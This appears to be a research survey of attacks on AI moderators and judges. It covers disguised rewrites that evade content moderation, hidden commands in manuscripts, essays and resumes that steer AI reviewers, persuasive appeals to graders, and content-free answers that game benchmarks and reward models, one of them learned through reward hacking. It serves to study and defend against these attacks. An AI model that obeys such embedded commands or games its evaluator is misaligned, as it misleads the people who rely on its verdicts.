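| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

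Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so twelve rounds with Qwen3-32B gained less than 3 points over submitting those posts unchanged. Rewriting with GPT-5.5 did worse than no rewriting because the model refused, produced a harmless version or returned a warning for 79.5% of requests. A determined attacker can choose the model that complies most often, so the DeepSeek result is more relevant to that case. But changing the attacking model also changed the model that rates the rewrites, so some of the difference may come from stricter or looser ratings.

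That rating is the weakest part of the measurement. The same model writes the disguised text and judges whether its meaning survives, and it may be able to read its own rewrites more easily than people can. Jian and colleagues checked the rating against human judgments of 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. People found that the harmful intent survived in 228 of the 272 rewrites the model had rated readable (83.8%) and in 128 of the 166 it had rated unreadable (77.1%). The model's rating therefore did little to separate readable rewrites from unreadable ones.

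The human check does not quite support Jian and colleagues' claim that their result is a conservative lower bound. They base the claim on the many rewrites that the model missed but people still found harmful. If 83.8% of the counted successes are real, the average success rate falls from 80.3% to about 67%, which is still far above the baseline. Adding readable rewrites that the model rejected would raise it again, to at most about 82% if every remaining rewrite passed moderation. These limits are rough because the check pooled rewrites from all 13 moderators and deliberately sampled equal numbers above and below the threshold.

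Human agreement may still overstate how much a stranger would understand. Under the starting instruction, the text must be something that a person who has seen the original can connect to it, but a shopper on the platform hasn't seen the original. For posts with contact details, a rewrite can be rated 3 even if the reader needs "substantial reasoning" to recover those details. Some customers will make that effort for something they already want, and others will scroll past. A better test would show people only the rewrite and ask them what it offers and how to reach the seller.

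EvoHarmBench contains no acceptable posts, so it cannot measure false positives, and a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result. This matters because the moderation prompts tell the models to pass a post when the evidence is insufficient. Jian and colleagues reply that the original and rewritten posts were judged under the same prompts, so leniency alone cannot explain the increase. But disguises work by removing clear evidence, so they affect a rule that requires such evidence more than a stricter one. A stricter prompt might shrink the increase but block more honest sellers, and the benchmark cannot measure that tradeoff.

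The simulated attacker also has unusually good access. It receives a verdict and a written reason for every rewrite, on up to 25 posts per round, with no penalty for failure. Hosseini and colleagues had already proposed temporarily blocking users after repeated failures. A platform that did this, or gave no reasons, would probably slow the attacker's search, although the early gains suggest an attacker may not need many rounds.

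Attackers can avoid some of that risk by practising on a different model. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three moderators (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, which is 14 to 21 percentage points above the share of original posts that the same moderators missed. An attacker who practised on one model would keep about 70% of the success rate on another. This is the strongest sign in the study that the disguises exploit something the models have in common.

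The results varied little between runs, with standard deviations below 1 point when the small models were tested three times on 20 clusters. However, the paper's list of its ten most vulnerable clusters conflicts with the main results. The highest pornography cluster on that list averages 88.0%, while the whole category averages 91.7%. A category's average cannot exceed its highest cluster's average, so the two figures probably come from different runs or different sets of models, and results for single clusters should be treated with caution.

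### Emoji and other languages

Jian and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is not specific to Chinese, though they accept that their disguises may not work in other languages. The closest evidence in English from language-model judges is Wei and colleagues' study of emoji, in which the judges checked a chatbot's answers for harmful content.

In the original study, the share of responses judged unsafe fell from 62.4% to 50.4% across ten judges and 552 responses. This is an average drop of 12 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. Individual judges ranged from a drop of 33 points to a small increase. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction in detection of "up to 12%" in one place and an average of 12% in another, but the original figure is an average in percentage points.

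Wei and colleagues ran two tests of emoji insertion. In one, they gave GPT-3.5 jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to produce content it should refuse) and asked it to write its answers with emoji inside the words. In the other, they inserted emoji into 1,432 existing harmful texts, at the positions that another model had identified as most disruptive. The table shows the percentage of texts that each judge marked as unsafe, without and with emoji.

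| Judge | Chatbot writes new answers | Emoji added to existing texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.9 → 31.0 | 81.3 → 35.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 56.7 → 45.7 | 79.1 → 51.3 |
| ShieldLM | 58.3 → 25.0 | 78.4 → 3.0 |
| WildGuard | 69.2 → 46.9 | 93.2 → 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.3 → 46.7 | 58.3 → 87.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84.1 → 77.5 | 96.2 → 98.2 |
| Gemini | 62.7 → 56.7 | 91.3 → 92.2 |
| Claude | 59.2 → 47.3 | 97.0 → 97.7 |
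| DeepSeek | 69.4 → 70.7 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 65.4 → 56.9 | Not tested |

The second test is closer to ordinary moderation because the wording stays the same and only the emoji change. The four small open judges at the top of the table performed much worse, while GPT-4, Gemini and Claude were almost unaffected and GPT-3.5 flagged more texts than before. Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have been trained on similar texts, and that this familiarity hid a weakness that the new chatbot answers exposed. The new answers might also have been less harmful, because GPT-3.5 wrote them afresh under a different prompt and the researchers checked for successful jailbreaks by looking for refusal phrases.

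Emoji also changed the meaning of the text for the commercial judges. In a comparison of several emoji, an innocent one usually lowered the share of text judged unsafe, while hostile ones often raised it. If emoji affected the judges only by breaking up tokens, both kinds would have similar effects.

This study's judges are much older than those in EvoHarmBench and its attack is fixed, so the comparison gives little reason to expect the same failure rate in English. It does suggest that mechanical tricks work less well against larger models. Jian and colleagues' strongest disguises, however, also use metaphor, coded phrases and changes of genre.

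Test sets in other languages could narrow the gap. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin, where changes designed for the Latin alphabet do not apply. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs toxic Korean sentences with neutral ones and gives a disguised version of each. This lets a tester check whether a model recognises toxicity or flags any garbled text, which EvoHarmBench cannot show. Neither test set lets the writer revise a post after a block, so neither can show whether the rise from 38% to 80% would recur outside Chinese.

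## Experiments on instructions placed inside submissions

In prompt injection, the submitter adds instructions for the judging model to follow. Researchers measure the effect by having a model judge the same submission with and without those instructions. If an essay scores 6 as written and 8 with only a command added, the measured effect is 2 points. Models can score identical text differently from one run to the next, so careful researchers run both versions several times and compare the averages.

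A success rate can include papers that would have passed anyway, as with the tea sellers' listings, and it includes more of them when the model reviewer is generous. Scores for injected papers alone are even harder to interpret. In *ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini-Pro rated a set of injected manuscripts slightly higher than Grok did. Those two models may be easier to manipulate, or they may just be more generous reviewers.

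### Handwritten commands and optimised text

Anyone who can submit a document can write a command into it without having access to the judge. They only have to guess that a model will read the text. Optimised text comes from an automated search that tries many versions against a model and keeps the ones that work best. Some searches use only the model's verdicts but need many of them. Others, such as the one described in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025), use the scores the model gives to each possible next token, which usually requires a copy of the model. In practice, a job applicant could run either kind of search only on an open model.

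Two groups tried optimised text on model judges in 2024. Raina and colleagues looked for short phrases that would raise the score of any text they were attached to, and the phrases they found carried over from a small open model to larger ones. Maloyan and Namiot report that Raina and colleagues also found judges much easier to manipulate when they scored texts singly than when they compared them. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Shi and colleagues designed their attack, JudgeDeceiver, to make a judge select the attacker's response over the alternatives. Comparison is therefore not a complete defence against a submitter who can optimise text against a suitable model.

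In April 2025, Maloyan and Namiot tested both kinds of text on three open models and two commercial ones. They used 50 examples from each of four tasks. Two tasks were about which answers people prefer, one was a general benchmark for comparing models, and one was code review. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for a plain command, a command after a string of rare words, a command blended into relevant text, and an adaptive search that kept revising the attack in response to the model's output.

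| Judge | Plain command | Rare words first | Blended in | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5 | 48.7 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| All five, attacker controls the submission | 42.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 53.2 |
| All five, attacker controls the operator's prompt | 58.7 | 47.2 | 62.4 | 68.5 |

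Attacks on the operator's prompt did better by 11.5 to 16.4 points, about 14 on average. Maloyan and Namiot put the gap at 15 to 17 points. Only the second-to-last row applies to ordinary submitters. The rows for individual judges probably combine both kinds of access, because their average for the plain command (49.3%) is close to the midpoint of the last two rows (50.5%). If so, the highest figure in the table, 73.8%, overstates what a submitter could achieve.

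These rates also count attacks that changed the score by 2 points without changing the verdict. Adaptive search changed the verdict in 26.3% of attacks on GPT-4 and 24.1% of those on Claude 3 Opus. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the paper's averages by task and by model should describe the same trials but differ by 1 to 2 points.

The string of rare words came from the winning entry in a public competition to write essays that model judges would disagree about. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, it made the command less effective on all five models. An entry can win such a competition by confusing only some judges, which does little to help someone who wants a high score from one judge.

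Practising on an open model had limited value. Text that had worked on one open model worked on another in 50% to 63% of attempts, but on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus in only 22% to 35%. The plain command succeeded in more than 60% of trials on the two preference tasks, but in about 40% on the benchmark and the code reviews. Maloyan and Namiot suggest this is because preferences are more subjective. Code also gives a judge something definite to check.

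### Peer review: when the model already likes the paper

Authors have hidden commands in real manuscripts. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS publish many of their papers with the human reviews, which researchers can use for comparison. Some reviewers paste papers into a chatbot without permission, and some conferences run their own review systems. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues study both situations in *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025). In both, the manuscript's author usually doesn't know the exact prompt given to the model.

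*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes an early pilot in which an inserted command had almost no effect on GPT-4o's reviews. The test used two papers that ICLR had rejected and a command, copied from real manuscripts, to write a positive review without negatives. GPT-4o reviewed the papers five times. It listed negatives anyway, and its reviews were positive with or without the command.

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. He added either nothing, a sentence praising the paper and asking for high scores, or a sentence condemning it and asking for low ones. The table shows the percentage of papers that each model rated as at least a borderline accept. For human reviewers, the figure was 43%.

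| Model | Nothing added | Praise added | Condemnation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94 | 99 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 |

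The instruction to praise the paper produced a gain of only 1 point with Mistral Medium, but the one-sentence instruction to condemn it completely controlled the model's rating. Most of these models already gave such high ratings that an author had little left to gain, even though Keuper's prompt stated that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions.

The last three models barely reacted to either sentence. Keuper speculates that models which follow instructions more precisely are easier to manipulate. These three often gave ratings that the review form doesn't allow and summarized the papers poorly, so their stability seems to reflect poor reviewing more than resistance to attack.

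Keuper's set-up favoured the attack because he placed the sentence directly in the prompt, ahead of the paper, where the model could easily have treated it as the reviewer's own opinion. He separately tested whether text hidden in a PDF would reach the prompt in practice. It did with ChatGPT's website and with tools that read the text stored in the PDF, but not with Google's Gemini website or with tools that read an image of the page.

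### One model, two very different results

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, also tested GPT-5-mini, but put the command inside the PDF. They used 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. Human reviewers rated these papers 5.70 out of 10 on average, and the model rated them 6.86 without the command. A general command to write a positive review raised the model's average by 0.35, to 7.21. The strengths and weaknesses it discussed hardly changed.

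Specific commands had a larger effect than the general one. When Zhu and colleagues demanded a perfect 10, GPT-5-mini gave one to 30% of the papers. It had never given a 10 to a clean paper or under the general command, so all of these scores can be attributed to the injection. A command to mention only one weakness also worked in 30% of reviews. The older GPT-4o-mini gave a 10 to nearly 57% of papers and listed a single weakness in up to 81%.

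Keuper's 46-point jump for GPT-5-mini and Zhu and colleagues' 0.35-point gain contradict each other less than they seem to. Although Zhu and colleagues asked the model to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each rating, it still rated 82% of the clean ICLR papers at 6 or above. The share that Keuper measured could therefore have risen by at most 18 points. The placement and wording of the inserted sentence may account for some of the remaining difference.

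A hidden command may add little when the model is already lenient. Zhu and colleagues worked out the lowest rating typical of accepted ICLR papers, and the model gave 479 of 500 rejected papers at least that rating without any injection. Instructing the model to act as a very tough reviewer cut the share of papers rated 8 from 50% to 7%. The operator's wording therefore changed ratings much more than the author's general command did.

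*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also reports little room for scores to rise in a test on rejected ICLR papers from a public archive. The clean versions already scored above the borderline for acceptance, possibly because authors had improved the papers after rejection and uploaded only the better ones. One of the review systems usually cut off the end of a long paper, where the command was, so the researchers added the command directly to that system's input. This is a fair way to test the model, but an author who put the command at the end of a long paper would usually have failed to get it to the model.

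*Invisible Text Injection*, a medical trial run in May 2025, avoided this problem by starting from manuscripts that the models rejected. It tested three commercial models with three ways of prompting them and four versions of a manuscript, each with and without hidden text. The hidden text made the models much worse at finding scientific flaws. Journal Metrics, a blog, reports that the hidden text raised acceptance from 0% to between 99.2% and 100% in what appears to be the published version in *JAMA Network Open*.

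### Torrielli's hidden instructions

The largest peer-review trial comes from the University of Turin. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, hid instructions in 100 NeurIPS and ICLR papers from before November 2022. They uploaded the papers to the ordinary websites of ChatGPT and Gemini, as a reviewer might. There were five families of instruction:

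- write a favourable review;
- write a harsh review;
- refuse to write a review;
- include a phrase with a hidden watermark;
- send the user to an outside website.

A conference could use the last three as traps for reviewers who rely on a chatbot when the rules forbid it.

In the preprint's 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the hidden instruction in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. *Scientometrics* published a much larger version in July 2026, with three positions in the document, five runs and 42,000 outputs. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports higher success rates for that version. The preprint figures in the table come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025), Torrielli's own account of the work.

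| Instruction | ChatGPT, preprint | Gemini, preprint | ChatGPT, journal | Gemini, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | 92.9% | 85.6% | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Refusal | 80.3% | 89.8% | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Watermark | 90.3% | 88.8% | 94.3% | 88.2% |

The rates for refusals and watermarks are better evidence of the hidden text's effect than the rates for favourable reviews. Without hidden text, a chatbot would almost never refuse to review a paper or insert a particular coded phrase, so the hidden text caused nearly all of these successes. Favourable reviews are common anyway, as Keuper's results show. Torrielli compares the tone of the steered reviews with that of human reviews of the same papers, so we can't tell how much praise the chatbot would have given a clean copy.

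Harsh reviews were harder to obtain. In the preprint, ChatGPT wrote one in 52.8% of trials and Gemini in 79%. Torrielli suggests that safety training makes ChatGPT less likely to criticise severely. Some of the other failures were partial, because the review followed the instruction but kept some reservations. A language model classified the outputs as successes or failures, and it agreed with human judgment on 95% of the outputs in a 7.5% sample.

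Torrielli describes using white text on a white background, and Gemini followed the instruction in most trials. This is hard to reconcile with Keuper's finding that Gemini's website did not pass on white or tiny text. Google may have changed how the site reads PDFs between the two tests, or a difference between the two groups' files may explain the results. An author who relied on either result could easily be wrong about what the reviewer's chatbot will read.

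Chatbots sometimes object to hidden instructions. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an informal test by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, used a real preprint containing a hidden command. Perplexity repeated the command's wording in its recommendation. ChatGPT called the hidden text "a significant integrity violation" and advised acceptance only if the authors removed it. But ChatGPT had recognised the preprint as one already flagged for hidden prompts, and a slight rewording of the command made it much more enthusiastic.

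### Grading essays with newer models

The best evidence of resistance comes from *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School study of about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. The models awarded up to 2 points on each of five criteria, for a total out of 10. Wanjura and colleagues anchored the scores near the middle of the scale to leave room for an increase. Most of the peer-review trials had lacked that room.

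The experiment tested a one-sentence command to give full marks and a paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions. Each was placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, and every model graded every version ten times. Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10.

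Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed, and GPT-5.2 showed only small effects with or without extra reasoning. But commands at the beginning or in the middle of the research papers raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave scores nearly 20 points higher on average. The long paragraph had up to six times the effect of the single sentence on GPT-4o mini and more than twice the effect on the three newer models, though its effects there were small.

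A grading model can resist an injected instruction without warning anyone about it. The newer models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, did so in 0.1%. GPT-4o mini never mentioned it. A teacher reading the model's comments would therefore rarely learn that a student had tried to cheat.

These results seem to conflict with the rates above 98% from Turin, although both studies date from 2026. The conflict may arise partly because the hidden text asked for different things. Wanjura and colleagues demanded full marks for papers that didn't deserve them under a fixed rubric. Torrielli's group asked for things that conflict less openly with a user's request, such as a warmer review or an extra phrase, and wrote some of the instructions to look like notes or settings belonging to the document. A model could resist the first kind of instruction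 and still follow the second. Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple commands and warn that more sophisticated ones might be more effective. Their results also don't show whether optimised text like that used in 2024 would work on these models.

### Commands in eight languages

Search companies and researchers use language models to judge how relevant a passage is to a query. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested two open models on passages that people had already rated. They inserted either a command or the query's words into the passages, in eight languages. The query's words contain no instruction, so inserting them resembles data injection or the keyword stuffing used on old search engines.

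The table shows the percentage of passages that each model rated as more relevant than people did. Vo and colleagues call these false positives, but the term means something different in moderation.

| Language of the insertion | GPT-OSS-20B, query words | GPT-OSS-20B, command | Qwen3-32B, query words | Qwen3-32B, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 22 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| English | 27 | 69 | 38 | 54 |
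| Russian | 30 | 38 | 35 | 62 |
| Vietnamese | 31 | 28 | 36 | 54 |
| Hebrew | 27 | 28 | 34 | 51 |
| Arabic | 28 | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Thai | 30 | 22 | 35 | 43 |
| Swahili | 26 | 18 | 30 | 35 |
| Irish | 25 | 21 | 31 | 31 |

Injected query words increased overrating in all the languages, but injected commands did not, although Vo and colleagues conclude that injections consistently do. On GPT-OSS, commands in Thai, Swahili and Irish left the rate at or below the baseline in the paper's table. The paper's text gives lower baselines, 19% for GPT-OSS and 23% for Qwen3, and by that measure only the Swahili command had no effect. Because the differences are only a few points, the choice of baseline determines whether some attacks count as having worked.

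The same study tested a defence called PromptArmor, in which a language model looks for injected text and removes it before the judge sees the passage. It worked well against commands in every language. The rate for English commands on GPT-OSS fell from 69% to 25%, and the rates for commands on Qwen3 fell to between 28% and 30%. The standard version mostly failed to remove query words, because a passage about a topic naturally contains the words of a query about it. A version modified to look for query words removed nearly all of them.

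Vo and colleagues then acted as adaptive attackers, inserting either reworded queries or natural-looking text that was irrelevant to the query. With PromptArmor in place, Qwen3 overrated up to 32% of passages containing reworded queries and up to 35% of those with irrelevant text. The highest rates for GPT-OSS were 23% and 24%, close to its baseline, so the evidence that these insertions defeat the filter is stronger for Qwen3.

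When a passage contained no clear injection, the filter sometimes removed or altered legitimate text, which could lead to wrong ratings. The tables don't include results for passages that were filtered but not attacked, so some of the remaining overrating may come from the filter rather than the attack.

### Why the results vary so much

Differences between models are the clearest cause. In the two trials that compare generations directly, GPT-4o mini was far easier to manipulate than its successors. Some newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, are still vulnerable. An operator who picks a small, cheap model to screen thousands of submissions may get one that is easier to manipulate.

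The effect of a command's language depended partly on the model. English commands were by far the most effective on GPT-OSS, but Russian beat English on Qwen3. Irish and Swahili commands were the least effective on both models. This may be because a model has to understand a command well to follow it. If so, models with better multilingual ability would be more vulnerable to commands in such languages, unless their training also taught them to ignore those commands.

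The trials had different results for where in a document an instruction works best. In Torrielli's preprint, instructions at the beginning outperformed those at the end by 13.6 points on ChatGPT and 10 on Gemini. Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with 62.7% of papers rated 8 when the general command was on the first page, 59.2% when it was in the middle and 61.1% when it was on the last page. Repeating the command three to nine times made no difference. In the Wharton trials, commands at the end had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, but the end was the most effective placement for GPT-4o mini. A scanner that checks only the first page would miss commands placed there.

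Having the model compare submissions seems to give some protection. Maloyan and Namiot report that inserted commands changed fewer comparison verdicts than scores, which agrees with Raina's earlier result. But the protection depends on the command. Baxi and colleagues added a command to resumes telling the model to rank the candidate first, and DeepSeek often obeyed it even when ranking ten candidates together. In the peer-review and grading trials, the model always rated one paper at a time, so these trials don't show how many of the undeserved high scores would have held up in a comparison with a paper that contained no command.

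## Experiments on persuasive wording and empty answers

A submitter can also try to improve a verdict without giving the model judge commands. The text might flatter the judge, claim that an expert approves, or defend a false answer in a sensible tone. Honest submitters try to be convincing too, so researchers need tasks in which the right verdict does not depend on wording. Mathematics problems are one example, because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong calculation correct.

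### Seven appeals added to wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used up to 100 questions from each of six sets of maths problems, from elementary arithmetic to college level. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a solution with a deliberate error, and people checked that the reasoning was easy to follow. Fourteen language models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive appeal.

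The table covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, the four judges with full results in the main paper. Four judges and six problem sets give 24 cases for each technique. The last column averages all the paper's printed results for these judges.

| Technique | What the added text does | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
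| Consistency | Claims that the judge approved similar work before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to reward the writer's effort | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Suggests that a logical judge will naturally agree | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert checked the solution | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
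| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship and admits possible flaws | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues measure the strength of each technique only in the cases where it worked, which makes all seven look effective. Across all 24 cases, the majority and pity techniques lowered the average score. Pity probably lowered it because the writer admits that the solution may be flawed.

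GPT-4o's scores rose in 14 of 42 cases and fell in the other 28, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that every judge is vulnerable. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six problem sets, by as much as 6.5%. Only appeals to consistency and reciprocity usually raised them.

The effects were also small in absolute terms. The largest rise was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average on one problem set from 3.88 to 4.19. The starting scores are more worrying, because the wrong solutions averaged about 3.5 out of 5 from the smaller Qwen model and 4.1 from GPT-3.5 before any persuasion. Some partial credit may be fair, but a school with a pass mark of 3 would probably pass many of these solutions anyway.

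Combining appeals had a larger effect. Using consistency and identity together raised the smaller Qwen model's scores by an average of 7.8%, or about a quarter of a point, compared with 2.4% and 1.5% when used separately. This was the largest increase among the 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair would raise scores less.

Hwang and colleagues also had this Qwen model compare two solutions to each of 100 questions, with an appeal added to only one of them. The most effective appeal raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. Most of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the other solution's win rate barely changed. The appeal seems to have settled close cases more often than it reversed a clear preference.

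Larger models were not reliably safer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 raised its scores more often than the 8-billion version, and GPT-4o did so more often than GPT-4o mini. The two Qwen models in the table were a partial exception. Scores rose in 30 of 42 cases for the larger model and about 40 for the smaller, but the larger one reacted more strongly to appeals to consistency.

Warnings helped only a little. When Hwang and colleagues told the smaller Qwen model to ignore persuasion, some appeals had less effect, but appeals to identity and reciprocity still worked. Asking the model to reason before scoring tended to increase the effect, because the appeal often became part of its reasoning. They tested these prompts on one judge and one problem set.

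The experiment compares solutions that contain an appeal with solutions that have no added text, so some of the effect could come from adding any sentence, whether or not it is persuasive. All the solutions were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether appeals also raise the scores judges give to correct ones.

### False explanations in plain language

A later experiment included correct answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The images included medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. The main set had 180 answers, 96 wrong and 84 correct. The judges had no answer key and gave each answer one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted either "incorrect"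 label as a rejection.

Each answer appeared alone and with several kinds of explanation, most of them 80 to 100 words long. One kind was a plain justification, and another was the reasoning a model had produced along with the answer. For the persuasive kind, a model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
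|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| With a plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| With the model's reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| With a persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made judges reject fewer answers of both kinds. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept. If CRR is the share of wrong answers rejected and IRR the share of correct answers rejected, then

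d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ × [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge that rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily.

Based on the averages in the table, a plain justification moves d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and c from −0.46 to −0.84. On average, the judges became more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion by calculating both values for each judge separately. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the increased leniency.

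Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each text contained. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections of wrong answers. When the model writing the explanation could see the image, threats lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, densely presented information by 14.4 and compliments by 14.3, compared with 12.7 for plain justifications.

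Rhetoric added little to the false explanations, so a calm one can do about as much damage as one with flattery added. Flattery alone was not tested, because every persuasive text was a rewrite that kept the original reasoning. Generic text that sounded like an explanation but contained nothing about the question made judges slightly stricter, so the specific support for the answer seems to matter.

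This is a problem for filters that look for manipulative language, such as the one proposed in *SCI-Defense*, because a plain false justification need not contain any. Looking for intent to deceive would not help either. The model that wrote the plain justifications had instructions not to invent visual details, so an honestly mistaken submitter could produce much the same text as a liar.

When the judges saw explanations, rejections of wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The other two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers, although Luna became more lenient on a separate test set.

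Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasion. They correctly answered 93% of 70 easier questions by themselves, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Ratings of wrong answers also rose more when Cai and colleagues merged the answer and its explanation into a single response, as essays and appeals usually do.

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the judge's instructions on ten of the judges. One warned that the explanation might bias the judge, and another that it might be persuasive. The two most effective additions were telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, which increased rejections of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and telling it to work out its own answer first, which increased them by 13% on the same measure. Results varied by model, and the conservative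 instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered another's by 1 point. The judge also needs something to check against when it works out its own answer. An image provides that, but a resume may contain only the candidate's own claims.

### Length, authority and style

Some features of writing can influence a judge even when the submitter isn't trying to manipulate it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judges favour long answers, fluent prose, cited authorities and attractive formatting. It also cites a finding that model judges penalise expressions of uncertainty while people do not. A job applicant who honestly writes "some experience with databases" could therefore lose to an equally knowledgeable applicant who writes "expert".

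People share some of these preferences. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that people chose the longer of two chatbot answers 64% of the time, GPT-4 68% and Llama 3 70B 78%. Longer answers are sometimes better, so only the difference between a model's rate and people's rate is good evidence of a fault in the model.

To test whether a judge model prefers answers that sound authoritative, researchers add signs of authority to answers. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) adds only an invented book citation. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented studies and academic jargon to wrong answers, and also rewrites the correct answers to sound casual and unsure. The first design is closer to what a submitter can do, since a job applicant, for example, cannot make a rival's resume worse. In the second, a judge that picks the wrong answer may be reacting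 to the false authority, the weaker wording of the correct answer, or both.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests seven biases. For four of them, it keeps the answer identical and changes only the text around it, for example to suggest prestige or popularity. For the other three (authority, length and tone), a model rewrites the answer, and human raters found no measurable change in quality. These controls make it easier to attribute a change in score to the judge's bias rather than to the quality of the answer.

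*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labels the writer of an answer as, for example, an expert or an uneducated person. It considers a judge faithful if the judge either gives the same verdict regardless of the label or cites the label as a reason for changing the verdict. This standard is fair when the judge can assess the whole answer. In hiring, however, the employer may want to know about education and expertise, so ignoring them would sometimes be a mistake.

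### Answers with no content

Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a program could win chatbot contests by returning the same text every time, without answering any questions. However, constant texts containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 chose between chatbot answers to 805 requests.

A different constant text had a win rate of 76.8% after the test's adjustment for length, and automated search raised this to 86.5%. The best verified chatbot at the time had 57.5%. The text imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt and gave the judge false material to compare, so it was closer to prompt injection than to persuasion. The length adjustment, meant to stop long answers from gaining an unfair advantage, raised the text's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%.

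Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that training collapsed when they used a model judge to reward another model. The model being trained had learned to write a stock opening phrase and stop, and the judge kept marking this as correct even though it did not imitate the prompt.

They then tested ten responses of this kind, either stock phrases or little more than punctuation, on five sets of questions. The judge was given the question and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched that answer. The next table shows how often it wrongly accepted a response. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one question set.

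| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
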